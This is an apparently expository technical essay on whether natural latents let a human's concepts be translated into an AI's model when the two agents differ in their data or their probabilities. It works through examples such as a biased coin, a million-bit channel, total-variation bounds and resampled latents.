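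Carol's coin from the earlier example also applies to agents with separate data. Suppose she flips it in four batches of 1,000. The human sees the first two batches, and the AI sees the last two and uses the coin's bias as its latent. The human's concept is the majority result of the first batch. Either of the AI's batches leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, so the AI's latent leaves at most 0.12 bits. This holds even though the agents share no flips, but it depends on all four batches coming from the same coin.

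The agents no longer have to agree on any probabilities, because they share no observables. Instead, the argument has to assume that a single variable explains everything the four instruments have in common and can be read off from each of them. The weaker assumption that each gauge alone is enough to work out the human's latent would also do. Both assumptions are about how thermometers relate to gauges, and neither agent has any data about that.

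### Two fair bits

A simple example (also not from the published work) shows how little we can learn from the separate data. The human's two readings are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The same is true of the AI's two readings. So each agent has found a perfect natural latent that carries 1 bit.

The human's bit and the AI's bit could always be equal, for example if both show whether the gas is hot. They could also always be opposite, or they could be independent, for example if the human's instruments respond to the temperature and the AI's respond to a valve in another building. The human's data look the same in all three cases, and so do the AI's. If the bits are always equal or always opposite, either latent determines the other. If they are independent, knowing the AI's latent leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the human's. If they match 90% of the time, about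 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The separate data are consistent with any rate of matching from 0 to 100%.

In the case of opposite bits, a translation exists, but anyone who assumes that the AI's 1 means the human's 1 will get every answer wrong, even if they are sure that the agents have the same latent. More values allow more wrong translations. If a temperature and an AI latent each have eight equally likely levels, the levels can be matched in 40,320 ways.

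Separate data can sometimes rule out a perfect translation when the two bits have unequal frequencies. If the human's bit is 1 on 70% of occasions and the AI's is 1 on 60%, they can't be the same bit under different labels. Even if they are as closely related as those frequencies allow, knowing the AI's bit leaves about 0.32 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty in the human's latent. But separate data can never establish a perfect translation, because they are always also consistent with the two bits being independent.

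### The marginal problem

Statisticians know this as a case of the marginal problem. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, define it as the problem of determining whether probability distributions over different but overlapping sets of variables fit some joint distribution over all the variables, and whether they fit only one. They credit the problem to Vorob'ev (1962) and Kellerer (1964), and *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) also cites work by Deming and Stephan from 1940. If a joint distribution exists, it generally isn't unique. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, note that without any overlap, the data sets give no information about how their variables depend on each other. The two fair bits are an example.

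Sharing some observables narrows the possibilities but often leaves more than one. Suppose both agents can see a lamp that is on half the time. The human finds that the lamp matches the human's bit 90% of the time, and the AI finds the same for its own bit. The two bits could then match each other anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time, and neither agent's data can narrow that range.

Knowing how the variables cause one another can determine their joint distribution. Janzing's *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (2018) gives an example in which one data set covers X and Y and another covers Y and Z. If X causes Y, Y causes Z, and there is no other connection, then X and Z are independent given Y, and only one joint distribution fits both data sets. In the lamp example, if the human's bit affects the AI's bit only through the lamp, the probability that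 the two bits match is exactly 82%. But the data don't show that there is no other connection, so someone has to know that already.

Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer causes and effects from data, have developed algorithms for data sets that share only some variables. In *Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets*, Triantafillou and Tsamardinos (2014) present one called COmbINE. It looks for the causal models that fit all the data sets at once, and reports which relationships are the same in every such model and which vary. They tried it on protein measurements from human immune cells. The type of instrument used could then measure only about 30 variables in a run, so the data sets covered different but overlapping sets of proteins.

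COmbINE assumes that a single causal mechanism produced all the data, but even then many models may fit. Dhir and Lee (2019), in *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery*, point out that earlier algorithms could return many consistent causal structures, because conditional independence tests often can't determine which of two variables is the cause. They reduce the number by adding methods that infer the direction of causation from a pair of variables. But many of these algorithms depend on independence tests within each data set, as *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* notes, so someone must have observed the tested variables together. Such a test can't be run on a thermometer reading and a gauge reading that no one has ever recorded together.

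Separate studies can still constrain each other if they share a variable. Gresele and colleagues consider one study of how a treatment affects recovery and another of how a rare condition affects recovery, with no study that measures all three. Many causal models fit the treatment study equally well and differ only about what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment. Further trials of the treatment alone couldn't distinguish these models. But the study of the rare condition rules out some of these models, because they can't be part of any joint model that fits both studies. By analogy, an AI's data could correct a human's causal beliefs if both have data on a common outcome.

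The overlap can also be hard to recognise when the variables differ in detail. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, one model of an ecosystem includes squirrels and deer, and another includes squirrels, red deer and fallow deer. The squirrels match directly, but the models overlap on deer only after someone maps red deer and fallow deer to deer. A human and an AI with very different sensors would need a similar map, and finding one is a large part of the translation problem.

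### Matching latents by their distributions

In one well-studied setting, researchers can recover the relationship without any joint observations if they make strong assumptions. *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (Sturma, Drton and colleagues, 2023) takes its motivation from single-cell biology. Imaging and sequencing each destroy the cell, so researchers can't do both to the same one. They end up with many images and many sequences from the same population, but no pairs.

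Their model treats the observations in each domain (here, images or sequences) as linear mixtures of latent variables, some of which are common to all the domains. They first apply independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into independent sources, to each domain alone. This gives the sources in each domain and their probability distributions. If a source in one domain has the same distribution as a source in another, they treat the two as the same source. The matched sources determine the joint distribution, which can then be used to predict, for example, a cell's image features from its gene expression.

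For this to work, no two sources can have the same distribution, even after one changes sign, and no source can have a symmetric distribution. The two fair bits break both rules, so one shared fair bit looks the same as two separate ones, and equal bits look the same as opposite bits.

If both bits were 1 on 70% of occasions, the method would match them and get the labels the right way round if they were the same bit. But it would also wrongly match two independent bits with those frequencies, because they would produce the same separate data. Sturma and colleagues say that if different latents can have the same distribution, it is in most cases impossible to identify which ones are shared. They also point out that distributions picked at random would almost never coincide exactly, but a human and an AI with limited data could confuse two distributions that were merely close. The method also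 can't handle nearly symmetric, bell-shaped distributions, which are common for quantities that add up many small effects.

More domains reduce the risk of false matches. In the paper's simulations, the method was much less likely to find too many shared latents with three domains than with two. An AI with several unrelated types of sensor might benefit in the same way, but the extra domains would only make coincidental matches less likely, because two distinct variables whose distributions really are identical would still match in every domain.

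### Joint observations, instruments and interventions

The human and the AI need very few joint observations to distinguish the three cases of the fair bits. If they record their bits on the same ten occasions, independent bits have only a 1 in 512 chance of matching every time or never. For the eight-level temperature, assuming the two latents are the same up to relabelling, they need about 14 joint occasions on average to see seven of the levels. The eighth then follows by elimination, which identifies the correct translation among the 40,320 possible ones.

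To make the comparison, the agents have to know which of the human's readings goes with which of the AI's. A clock that both can read would be enough, even though the time of day gives no information about the gas. Without some way to pair their readings, they could watch the same vessel for years and still be in the same position as the biologists with their separate images and sequences.

Another option is to use an instrument that both agents can read. Suppose the human sees X1 and a display Z, while the AI sees X3 and the same display. If each agent's latent is natural over their two observables, Z determines both latents. Anyone who knows how to read the latents from Z can then calculate how much one reveals about the other without comparing X1 with X3. The lamp in the earlier example didn't determine this amount because it matched each bit only 90% of the time.

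A single shared display allows this check but doesn't guarantee a good result; the theorem's guarantee needs two shared parts. Suppose the display has one light for the temperature and another for an unrelated valve. X1 tracks the first light and X3 tracks the second. Each agent has a perfect natural latent that it can read from the display, but the two latents are independent.

Someone could also intervene by heating the vessel on days chosen by coin toss and telling both agents which days those were. If the thermometer and gauge readings both rise on those days and not on others, that is evidence they respond to the same thing. The heating schedule becomes an observable both agents share, and because a coin toss decided it, the weather or the season can't explain the result.

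The person has to heat the gas, not the instruments. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos work with "hard" manipulations, which remove every other influence on a variable, as when an experimenter assigns mice to diets at random. Holding a flame against the thermometers is roughly a manipulation of this type. It sets their readings regardless of the gas's temperature, so the gauges won't move, even though both sets of instruments normally track the same temperature. An electric heater could also interfere with the gauges' wiring and make them rise for an unrelated reason, so it would be wise to repeat the test with a different source of heat.

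### Does widely redundant information reach every observer?

Without joint observations, the case for a common latent depends on the assumption about the world. That assumption would be modest if the information in human concepts were present nearly everywhere, so that almost any sensor would pick it up. An author comment on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* makes a related claim in reply to the worry that agents have far too many latents for most of them to matter. Some latents are natural over much larger regions of space and time than others. The features that cats share are spread across all the world's cats, while one cat's genome is found only in that cat's cells. The shared features are therefore more likely to be relevant to a given agent, unless it expects to spend time near that particular cat. By the same reasoning, an AI with unfamiliar sensors is more likely to have encountered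 the shared features.

The commenter objected that the features cats share may not be the ones that matter most. Cats are very important to a mouse but have little effect on most other agents. The author's claim was only about what is likely, so it allows for such exceptions.

Concepts may also depend on the scale at which an observer works. Measurement is a physical interaction, so an observer's data depend on how its instruments interact with the world. Most cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and most microphones record the range that human ears can hear. Physics uses different concepts at different scales, and these don't always fit together. For example, ray optics works well when the wavelength of light is negligible, but it predicts infinite brightness where rays come to a focus, so wave theory is needed there. An observer at another scale might therefore find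 different redundant structure and have no use for the human's concepts.

Scale can decide whether a latent is natural. In a simple model of a magnet, a large grid of tiny magnets has an overall direction, up or down with equal probability, and each tiny magnet points that way 60% of the time. An observer whose two parts are single tiny magnets can hardly detect the direction, because seeing one magnet leaves 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If the tiny magnets are independent given the direction, an observer whose parts are two distant patches of 1,000 tiny magnets each can read the direction from either patch with almost no chance of error. The overall direction is a natural latent for the second observer but not for the first. The first observer could still find it by grouping many small readings, so a difference in scale isn't always permanent.

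Temperature appears at first to support the argument from scale. In a dilute gas, it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the light inside a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. The two temperatures have nothing in common at the microscopic level, yet they are equal when the gas and the light are in equilibrium with each other. An observer who can detect only molecules and one who can detect only light would then arrive at the same latent from entirely different data, as the human and the AI did with the thermometers and the gauges.

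Whether agents with different sensors can share a concept depends on how many types of measurement carry the information, which is different from how much space the information covers. The colour of a bicycle frame can be read from any patch of the frame in a photograph, but a sonar can't detect it. Both a camera and a sonar can detect the bicycle's shape. A dog can be recognised by its face, its bark or its DNA, so three observers with no instrument in common could all have the concept. Who owns the dog may show up only in paperwork and in how people behave, so an AI with data on neither couldn't learn it.

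## How much disagreement about probabilities can the guarantee bear?

So far, the human and the AI have differed mainly in what they observe. Suppose now that Alice and Bob model the same observables and divide them into the same parts, but give them different probabilities. The theorem's bound,

H(ΛA | ΛB) ≤ m + r1 + r2

requires the errors of Bob's mediator and Alice's redund to come from one distribution. Bob's is the one to use, since the aim is to find Alice's concept in Bob's model. Her concept amounts to a rule for getting a value from the data, so we can apply the rule to the data Bob expects and calculate r1 and r2 under his probabilities. The bound then holds however much the two agents disagree. But Alice knows only her own values of r1 and r2, and Bob's may be much larger.

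### Certainties that both agents share

Suppose Alice is certain that f1(X1) = f2(X2) and uses the common value as her latent. If Bob gives no probability to anything Alice rules out, he is certain of the equality too. Any exact mediator he uses then determines Alice's latent, even if his probabilities are otherwise nothing like hers. For each value of his latent, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent as well. Two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither of them can vary. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with a single value of Alice's. (This is an elementary consequence of the published argument, not a published result.)

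For example, suppose two thermometers in a gas each show "hot" or "cold". Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that both show hot and a 10% chance that both show cold, while Bob thinks the chances are 10% and 90%. They disagree strongly about the gas, but both are certain that the thermometers match, so the translation is perfect.

Alice's latent may still fail to mediate under Bob's distribution. Suppose each thermometer also has a light that is on half the time. Alice thinks the two lights are independent of each other and of the temperature. Bob thinks they match 90% of the time, because both respond to humidity. He still gives no probability to anything Alice rules out, so his latent determines hers. But under his probabilities, the two devices still share about 0.53 bits of information once the temperature is known. Bob needs a latent for humidity, which cannot be recovered from Alice's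 latent.

The condition applies in only one direction. Alice may give some probability to outcomes that Bob rules out, but Bob must rule out any outcome that breaks Alice's equality. If Alice is the human and Bob is the AI, the AI has to share the human's certainties. A well-informed AI might not, because it may know of faults that the human has never considered, such as a thermometer that sticks once in a billion readings. It would be reassuring if such a small doubt could do only a little damage.

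### A million-bit channel

Disagreement about probabilities can weaken the guarantee enormously. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post about the theorem, shows this with a counterexample. Let X1 be a million random bits that someone sends into a channel, and let X2 be the million bits that come out. Either the channel copies its input, so X2 = X1, or it outputs random noise unrelated to the input. Alice believes the copying hypothesis but gives the noise hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Bob believes the noise hypothesis and gives the copying hypothesis the same tiny probability.

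Alice expects almost only matching pairs of messages, and Bob expects mismatched pairs. Each gives every pair of the kind they expect about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that the other gives it, so the KL divergence between them is about 50 bits in each direction. That seems small for data made up of two million bits.

Alice can use the message X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X1 determines it. The only error is in determining it from X2, which fails if the channel is noisy. Alice's average uncertainty about the message given X2 is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Bob can use a constant as his latent, which has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the information that X1 and X2 share under Bob's probabilities, which is also about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Both latents are natural to within a billionth of a bit, but Alice's carries a million bits and Bob's carries none.

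In the same construction with a message of N bits and a doubt of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the naturality errors are about N/2ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If the message were a trillion bits long and the doubt stayed at 2⁻⁵⁰, the latents would differ by a trillion bits, but the errors would still be under a thousandth of a bit and the divergence about 50 bits. So a useful bound on the difference between two natural latents cannot depend only on their naturality errors and the KL divergence between the agents.

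### Which step fails?

The counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two small errors belong to different distributions:

| | Under Alice's probabilities | Under Bob's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error of Bob's empty latent | about 1,000,000 bits | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits |
| Redundancy error of Alice's latent, given X2 | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

The errors in either column add up to about a million bits, which is a correct bound on the translation loss but too large to be useful to Alice. It would be a mistake to add the two small numbers, each of which comes from the agent who owns the latent.

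The Factorization Transfer rule in the appendix of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper does not prevent this. Under this rule, if one distribution satisfies a factorisation exactly and a second diverges from it by ε bits, the second satisfies the same factorisation with an error of at most ε. The rule does not apply here because Bob's distribution makes X1 and X2 only approximately independent, to within a billionth of a bit. Alice's distribution diverges from his by only 50 bits, but it is a million bits away from independence.

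The rule doesn't apply because Bob's distribution isn't exactly independent. An agent certain of the noise hypothesis would give each output a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), whatever the input, so a perfect copy would be a million bits of evidence against that agent. It is only 50 bits of evidence against Bob, because he has some doubt about the noise hypothesis. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so Alice's distribution can be a million bits from exact independence even though it is 50 bits from Bob's, and Bob's is a billionth of a bit from exact independence.

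### A coin that Bob is sure is fair

Disagreement can also break the guarantee in a more everyday case, which is not from the published work. Carol again flips her coin in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias equally likely, and her concept is the majority result of the first batch. Bob watches the same flips but is certain that the coin is fair.

Under Carol's probabilities, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Under Bob's, the flips are already independent without a latent, so the second batch gives no information about the first, and the redundancy error is the full entropy of the majority result. The paper's calculation counts exactly 500 heads as a majority of heads, so a majority of heads has a probability of about 0.513 and the entropy is 0.9995 bits.

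The KL divergence from Bob's distribution to Carol's is nevertheless small, about 4.4 bits. Bob gives every sequence of 2,000 flips a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Carol gives a sequence with k heads a probability of 1/2,001 divided by the number of sequences with k heads. The divergence is the average, over Bob's distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of his probability to hers. It equals log₂(2,001) minus the entropy of the number of heads in 2,000 fair flips, which is 10.97 − 6.53 bits. If the coin is fair, Carol will predict almost as well as Bob, because she will soon see that the bias is close to one half.

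In the other direction, the divergence is about 552 bits, because Bob will usually predict very badly if the coin's bias could be anything. The coin example is therefore less paradoxical than the channel example, where both divergences are small. An observer would notice the problem by checking both directions, but not by assuming that Bob is right and measuring only how much worse Carol's predictions are.

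Bob and Carol agree about which sequences of the 2,000 flips are possible, but this doesn't help them as it helped the agents with the thermometers. Carol was confident, but not certain, that the two majorities would match, and Bob doesn't share her confidence.

### A bound that does work

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is a better measure for this purpose. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. In the channel example, Alice is almost certain that the output will equal the input and Bob is almost certain that it won't, so the distance is almost exactly 1. For Carol and Bob's 2,000 flips, it is about 0.93.

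A small total variation distance does limit the damage, because conditional entropy can't change much over a short distance. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved how much it can change. If two joint distributions of a pair of variables are at most d apart, and the uncertain variable has K possible values, then its conditional entropy given the other variable differs between them by at most

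b = d · log₂(K − 1) + h(d)

Here h(d) is the entropy of an event with probability d. The formula holds for d up to 1 − 1/K. *Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy* (Berta, Costa Rico and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof and extends the result to larger distances, where the limit is log₂ K.

Alhejji and Smith's proof gradually moves probability around until one distribution has no uncertainty left, without increasing the distance between the two or reducing their difference in entropy. In the resulting worst case, one agent is certain of a particular value, while the other gives that value probability 1 − d and spreads the remaining d evenly over the other K − 1 values. The second agent's entropy is exactly b.

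The following application to natural latents is an elementary consequence of their inequality. Apply Alice's rule for calculating her latent to both agents' distributions over the data. Using the same rule on both can't increase the distance between them, so each of her redundancy errors can be at most b larger under Bob's probabilities than under her own. If we put this into the theorem, we get

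H(ΛA | ΛB) ≤ m + r1 + r2 + 2b

where m comes from Bob's model and r1 and r2 now come from Alice's. If X1 alone fixes her latent exactly, as it does for Carol's majority result, then one redundancy error is zero for both agents and the extra term is b instead of 2b.

At d = 0.001, h(d) is about 0.011 bits. For a latent of 20 bits, b is about 0.02 + 0.011 = 0.031 bits, which is negligible. For a latent of a million bits, b is about 1,000 bits, so the same disagreement could make a large concept lose more information than most human concepts contain.

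A loss of 1,000 bits can occur. Suppose Alice is certain that the million-bit channel copies its input, and Bob thinks it has a 0.001 probability of outputting noise. Bob's latent is the message if the channel copies it, and the word "noise" if it doesn't. This latent mediates exactly between the input and the output. It determines Alice's latent 99.9% of the time, and the rest of the time it leaves all million bits of the input unknown. The average loss is 1,000 bits, almost exactly the limit.

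The average is misleading here because the translation is nearly always perfect. Another elementary argument bounds the frequency of errors directly. Let q be Alice's probability that the two parts give different values for her concept, f1(X1) ≠ f2(X2). Bob's probability for the same event is at most q + d. If his latent mediates exactly, f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent given any value of it. Two independent quantities can't match more often than either takes its most likely value, so someone who knows Bob's latent and guesses the most likely value of f1(X1) will be wrong with probability at most q + d, however many bits the concept contains. If Bob's latent mediates only approximately, the bound has an additional term. In the channel example, the bound is 0.1%.

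A small distance is enough for translation, but it isn't required. Suppose a third observer, Dan, thinks that Carol's coin has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. He expects about 600 or 1,400 heads in 2,000 flips, while she considers every number of heads equally likely, so the distance between their distributions is about 0.89. But Dan is almost certain that both batches will have the same majority, so his latent (which of the two biases the coin has) determines Carol's concept almost perfectly. If we compare only their probabilities for the majority in each batch, the distance falls to about 0.02.

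This suggests that people should compare two agents' probabilities for the concept in question, not for all the data. If they have access to the AI's predictive distribution, they could skip the distance and use that distribution to calculate how often the two parts would give different answers.

### Would a slightly better predictor keep human concepts?

In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one reader saw a hopeful application of the theorem. If it still held when agreement about the observables was only approximate, there would have to be an approximate mapping between human concepts and some of a superintelligence's wherever the superintelligence predicted only a little better than people do. The authors pointed out in reply that the theorem isn't always robust to approximate agreement.

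The channel and the coin show how the claim can fail. If an AI's probabilities are correct, the average number of extra bits a human needs to record the data is the KL divergence from the AI's distribution to the human's. Suppose the human is nearly sure that the million-bit channel copies its input, while the AI is nearly sure, correctly, that it outputs noise. The AI would need about 2,000,000 bits to record the input and output efficiently, and the human would need about 2,000,050. The human needs only 0.0025% more bits, but the AI has nothing from which to recover the human's million-bit concept. If the AI knows that Carol's coin is fair, Carol needs 4.4 extra bits in 2,000, or about 0.2%, and the AI has no latent for the majority result.

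The claim is true if the advantage is small enough in absolute terms. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation distance to at most √(0.35 × KL divergence in bits). An advantage of 0.01 bits over the whole of X1 and X2 therefore means a distance of at most 0.059, and by the argument above, the mismatch rate rises by at most about six percentage points. To guarantee the distance of 0.001 used in the earlier calculations, the AI's advantage would have to be below about three millionths of a bit. A person and an AI predicting something as complex as a video or a month of weather are unlikely to be that close, even if nobody could notice the difference in any single prediction.

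A larger advantage in prediction doesn't mean the mapping fails. An AI might predict the weather far better than people and still agree that this morning's and this evening's barometer readings lead to the same conclusion about whether a storm is passing. An overall prediction score can't distinguish that AI from one whose entire advantage comes from knowing that the human concept is mistaken.

### Does the mapping survive as the AI learns more?

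Another reader suggested that the agents need to agree only at the start. Suppose a human and an AI assign the same probabilities to some future observables, and the human's concept is redundant over them. The AI then gathers information, and the human works out the concept's value from the AI's latents without seeing the observables. The reader expected the deterministic relationship between the latents to last through these updates. The authors replied that they would expect the lack of robustness to cause trouble in exactly this type of update.

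The reader is right in the exact case, where the AI's latent determines the human's concept with certainty. A Bayesian agent updates by conditioning, which never gives positive probability to something the agent had already ruled out, so the latent will still determine the concept whatever the AI learns. This doesn't hold for an AI that replaces its model, because the new model may allow things the old one ruled out.

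Approximate mappings hold up less well when the AI learns something new. Suppose that, beforehand, the AI's latent leaves ε bits of uncertainty about the human's concept. New information can't increase this uncertainty on average. But the average weights each possible piece of news by its probability, so after news that had probability p, the uncertainty could be as high as ε/p. This limit stays close to ε if the news was likely, but very surprising news can ruin the translation.

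The limit is almost exact for the million-bit channel. Suppose both agents start with Alice's probabilities, the human's concept is the channel's input, and the AI's latent is its output. The output leaves 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits of uncertainty about the input. The AI then learns that the channel outputs noise, which had a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Dividing the uncertainty by this probability gives about a million bits, and the AI's uncertainty does rise to a million bits, because its latent now carries no information about the input.

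If the concept is only approximately redundant, less surprising news can make the AI's latent almost useless for predicting it. Suppose an AI shares Carol's uniform prior and uses the coin's bias as its latent. Knowing the bias leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Carol's concept, the majority result of her first batch. The AI then measures the coin and finds that the bias is between 0.49 and 0.51, which Carol gave a 2% chance. The exact bias now leaves about 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, even though the AI knows the coin's bias more precisely than before.

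Further learning tends to help if both agents receive the same information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a result of this type dating back to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. Two agents with different prior beliefs about an unknown parameter, such as a coin's bias, see the same growing set of data. If they agree about which events have zero probability, they eventually give similar probabilities to all future events, meaning that the total variation distance between their predictions becomes small. The extra term in the bound therefore shrinks towards zero for any concept of fixed size.

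If the channel either always copies or always outputs noise, Alice and Bob would agree after a single message. A perfect copy would raise Bob's odds on copying from about 2⁻⁵⁰ to about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰. If the channel outputs noise, the output would almost certainly differ from the input, and Alice would have to rule out copying. The counterexample therefore describes two agents with strong opinions about a channel they have never seen in use. People and AI systems have both seen a great deal of the world, so such extreme disagreement is less likely about common things than about rare or new ones.

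The coin example is different because Bob gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, while Carol gives that event probability 0. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this kind of agreement about zero probabilities is essentially necessary for two agents' opinions to merge. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, Bob will never learn this, however many flips he and Carol watch.

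If the coin is fair, Carol will come to predict any fixed number of further flips much as Bob does, but she will lose her concept. After a million flips, about half of them heads, she will expect the next two batches of 1,000 to be almost independent. The majority result of one batch will then have a redundancy error of nearly 1 bit under her own probabilities. The agents will agree, and the bound will apply to them again, but it will no longer be informative about the majority result. The AI in the reader's proposal can't rely on shared learning in any case, since it gathers information that the human doesn't have.

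### Should agents so far apart have the same concepts?

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* says that Alice's and Bob's distributions are intuitively very different, and that a small KL divergence arguably doesn't mean that two distributions are close. It also expresses reluctance to give up KL divergence, because the measure fits well with information theory and with methods from thermodynamics that can hopefully be used later. The proofs in the 2025 paper also depend on KL divergence, since they repeatedly split it into one term for each variable.

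Several readers questioned whether the counterexample is a problem. One gave the example of researchers with two rival theories for predicting brain activity, who reorganise their concepts after a short paper reports a clever experiment that settles the matter. The researchers could have learned the same thing from the raw data or from the abstract, so the size of the change has little to do with the number of bits they received. Another reader compared such changes to phase transitions, and thought that they should happen but would like them to be rare. On this view, Alice and Bob live in "very epistemically different worlds", because one thinks that the channel carries messages and the other thinks that it is broken, and it would be strange if they had the same concepts.

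This seems right for the channel. If it outputs noise, there is no common content for a latent to capture, and a theory that implied there was some in Bob's model would be wrong. It is also right for the coin, because if Bob is correct, the majority of one batch gives no information about the next. But a person who wants an AI to act on a human concept needs to know when the concept has disappeared from the AI's model. The theorem doesn't help them detect this, because the human's redundancy errors, calculated under the human's probabilities, are just as small when it happens.

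The readers also disagreed about how often this would happen. One thought humans and language models were probably close enough in whatever sense matters, even if KL divergence doesn't measure it, because an AI's training data and a person's life experience don't differ the way Alice's and Bob's beliefs do. Another answered that people had hoped to share a concept just by pointing to the observables it concerns, and that the counterexample shows this isn't always enough. Neither had measurements to support their view.

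Another objection was that a realistic agent wouldn't look for a single latent over a mixture of two incompatible hypotheses. It would keep one set of concepts for a working channel and another for a broken one, and assign a probability to each case. Alice and Bob could then have the same concepts and disagree only about which set applies.

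## Which repairs for disagreement have been proposed, and what do they achieve?

An agent with one set of concepts for a working channel and another for a broken one is treating its probabilities as a mixture of distributions over the data, one for each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability. In the million-bit example, Alice and Bob mix the same two distributions and disagree only about the weights. Alice could therefore try to guard against this kind of disagreement by checking that her concept would still be natural if the weights changed.

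### Concepts that survive a change of weights

A theorem from the same line of research, posted on LessWrong, supports this idea. It applies when several distributions cover the same observables and one fixed rule determines a latent's value, or its probabilities, from the complete data. If the latent is natural under a mixture of these distributions and stays natural as the mixture weights change, then it is natural under each distribution.

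The redundancy half needs only one set of weights. Let e be the redundancy error for X1 under the mixture, H(Λ | X1), and let eₖ be the same error under hypothesis k, which has weight wₖ. Telling someone which hypothesis is true can't increase their average uncertainty about Λ, so

e ≥ H(Λ | X1, hypothesis) = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + …

None of the terms on the right is negative, so each is at most e:

eₖ ≤ e / wₖ

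A concept with an error of 0.01 bits under an even mixture of two hypotheses therefore has an error of at most 0.02 bits under either one. If a hypothesis has a weight of only 2⁻⁵⁰ in the mixture, the bound on the error under it is about 11 trillion bits, which is too large to be useful for a message of a million bits. A better proof could not lower the bound much, because it is the same limit as for surprising news in the last section, and the million-bit channel almost reaches it.

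Mediation is harder because variables that are dependent under each hypothesis can be independent under a mixture of them. Suppose two fair bits are always equal under one hypothesis and always opposite under the other. If the hypotheses have equal weights, the bits are independent under the mixture, so a constant is a perfect natural latent for it. Under either hypothesis alone, the constant has a mediation error of 1 bit.

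The simplest way to exclude such cases is to require small errors at every possible choice of weights. This makes the theorem trivial, because one choice gives all the weight to a single hypothesis, and the post itself calls this notion of robustness overly strong. The post's more ambitious version requires only that the error's gradient be "(locally) zero", so that small changes in the weights don't affect the error. If the gradient only has to be zero at a single set of weights, the two fair bits are a counterexample (an elementary check, not a published result). The constant's mediation error is lowest at equal weights, so its gradient there is zero, but the theorem's conclusion is false. If the gradient has to be zero over a range of weights, the two bits don't meet the condition. But when the data have finitely many possible values, an error that doesn't change over a range of weights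 is the same at all weights, so a small error is small at every choice of weights, as in the simple version.

One reader illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of closing prices for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm thinks that "market factors" explain how the prices move together, and that it can estimate those factors from either half of the companies, split by taking every other name in alphabetical order. If both claims hold for every weighting of the models, then all the models take market factors into account. The claims won't hold for every weighting if one of the models outputs random prices.

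The published work doesn't apply the test to the million-bit channel. If we do, Alice's message and Bob's constant both fail at equal weights, because the message has a redundancy error of about 500,000 bits and the constant has a mediation error of about the same size. But a latent from the last section passes. It is the message if the output matches the input, and the word "noise" if it doesn't. Its mediation error is practically zero at any weights. Its redundancy error is never more than 1 bit, because someone who sees only the input is unsure only about whether the channel copied it.

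At Alice's and Bob's actual weights, this redundancy error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, so the latent is natural for both of them. Bob's model determines the latent's value almost perfectly, but that value is almost always "noise". This seems like the right translation, because Alice wanted to find a message in Bob's model and learns that in his view there isn't one.

To build such a latent, Alice had to know which hypothesis Bob believed. A human can test a concept only against alternatives that someone has written down, and an AI's probabilities may not be a mixture of them. The theorem also doesn't help if the agents observe different data, because all its distributions are over the same observables.

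### Resampled latents

Another repair, suggested in the post that introduced the million-bit channel, is to choose each agent's natural latent more carefully. Several latents can be natural to about the same precision under one agent's probabilities, but some may stay closer to natural than others when the probabilities change.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a standard way to construct a natural latent. For two parts, X1 and X2, the agent draws a new value for each from its own probabilities for that part given the other, and the pair of new values is the latent. If the two parts have a natural latent in common, the new values preserve it and replace everything else with fresh noise. The resampled latent is "competitively optimal" under the stochastic definition, meaning its errors are at most a fixed multiple of those of any other natural latent. The published proof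 of this needs at least three parts.

In the channel example, Alice's two new values are nearly always copies of the message, each with an independent 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being noise. Bob's are nearly always noise, each with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being a copy. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the data. But according to the post, if both agents are given the same value of the latent, the conclusions they draw from it about the data differ by only about 100 bits on average.

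A direct calculation (not in the post) confirms the figure. If the latent consists of two identical strings, as Alice expects, both agents conclude that the channel copied that string, and they agree almost perfectly. The disagreement comes from the values Bob expects, two unrelated strings. Bob then concludes that the channel is noisy and that the strings carry no information. For Alice, that explanation requires three events with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ each: a noisy channel and two noisy draws. She has three other explanations that require only one such event. For example, the channel may have copied the first string and one of the draws may have been noise. She therefore gives Bob's explanation a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰/3, which makes the divergence about 102 bits.

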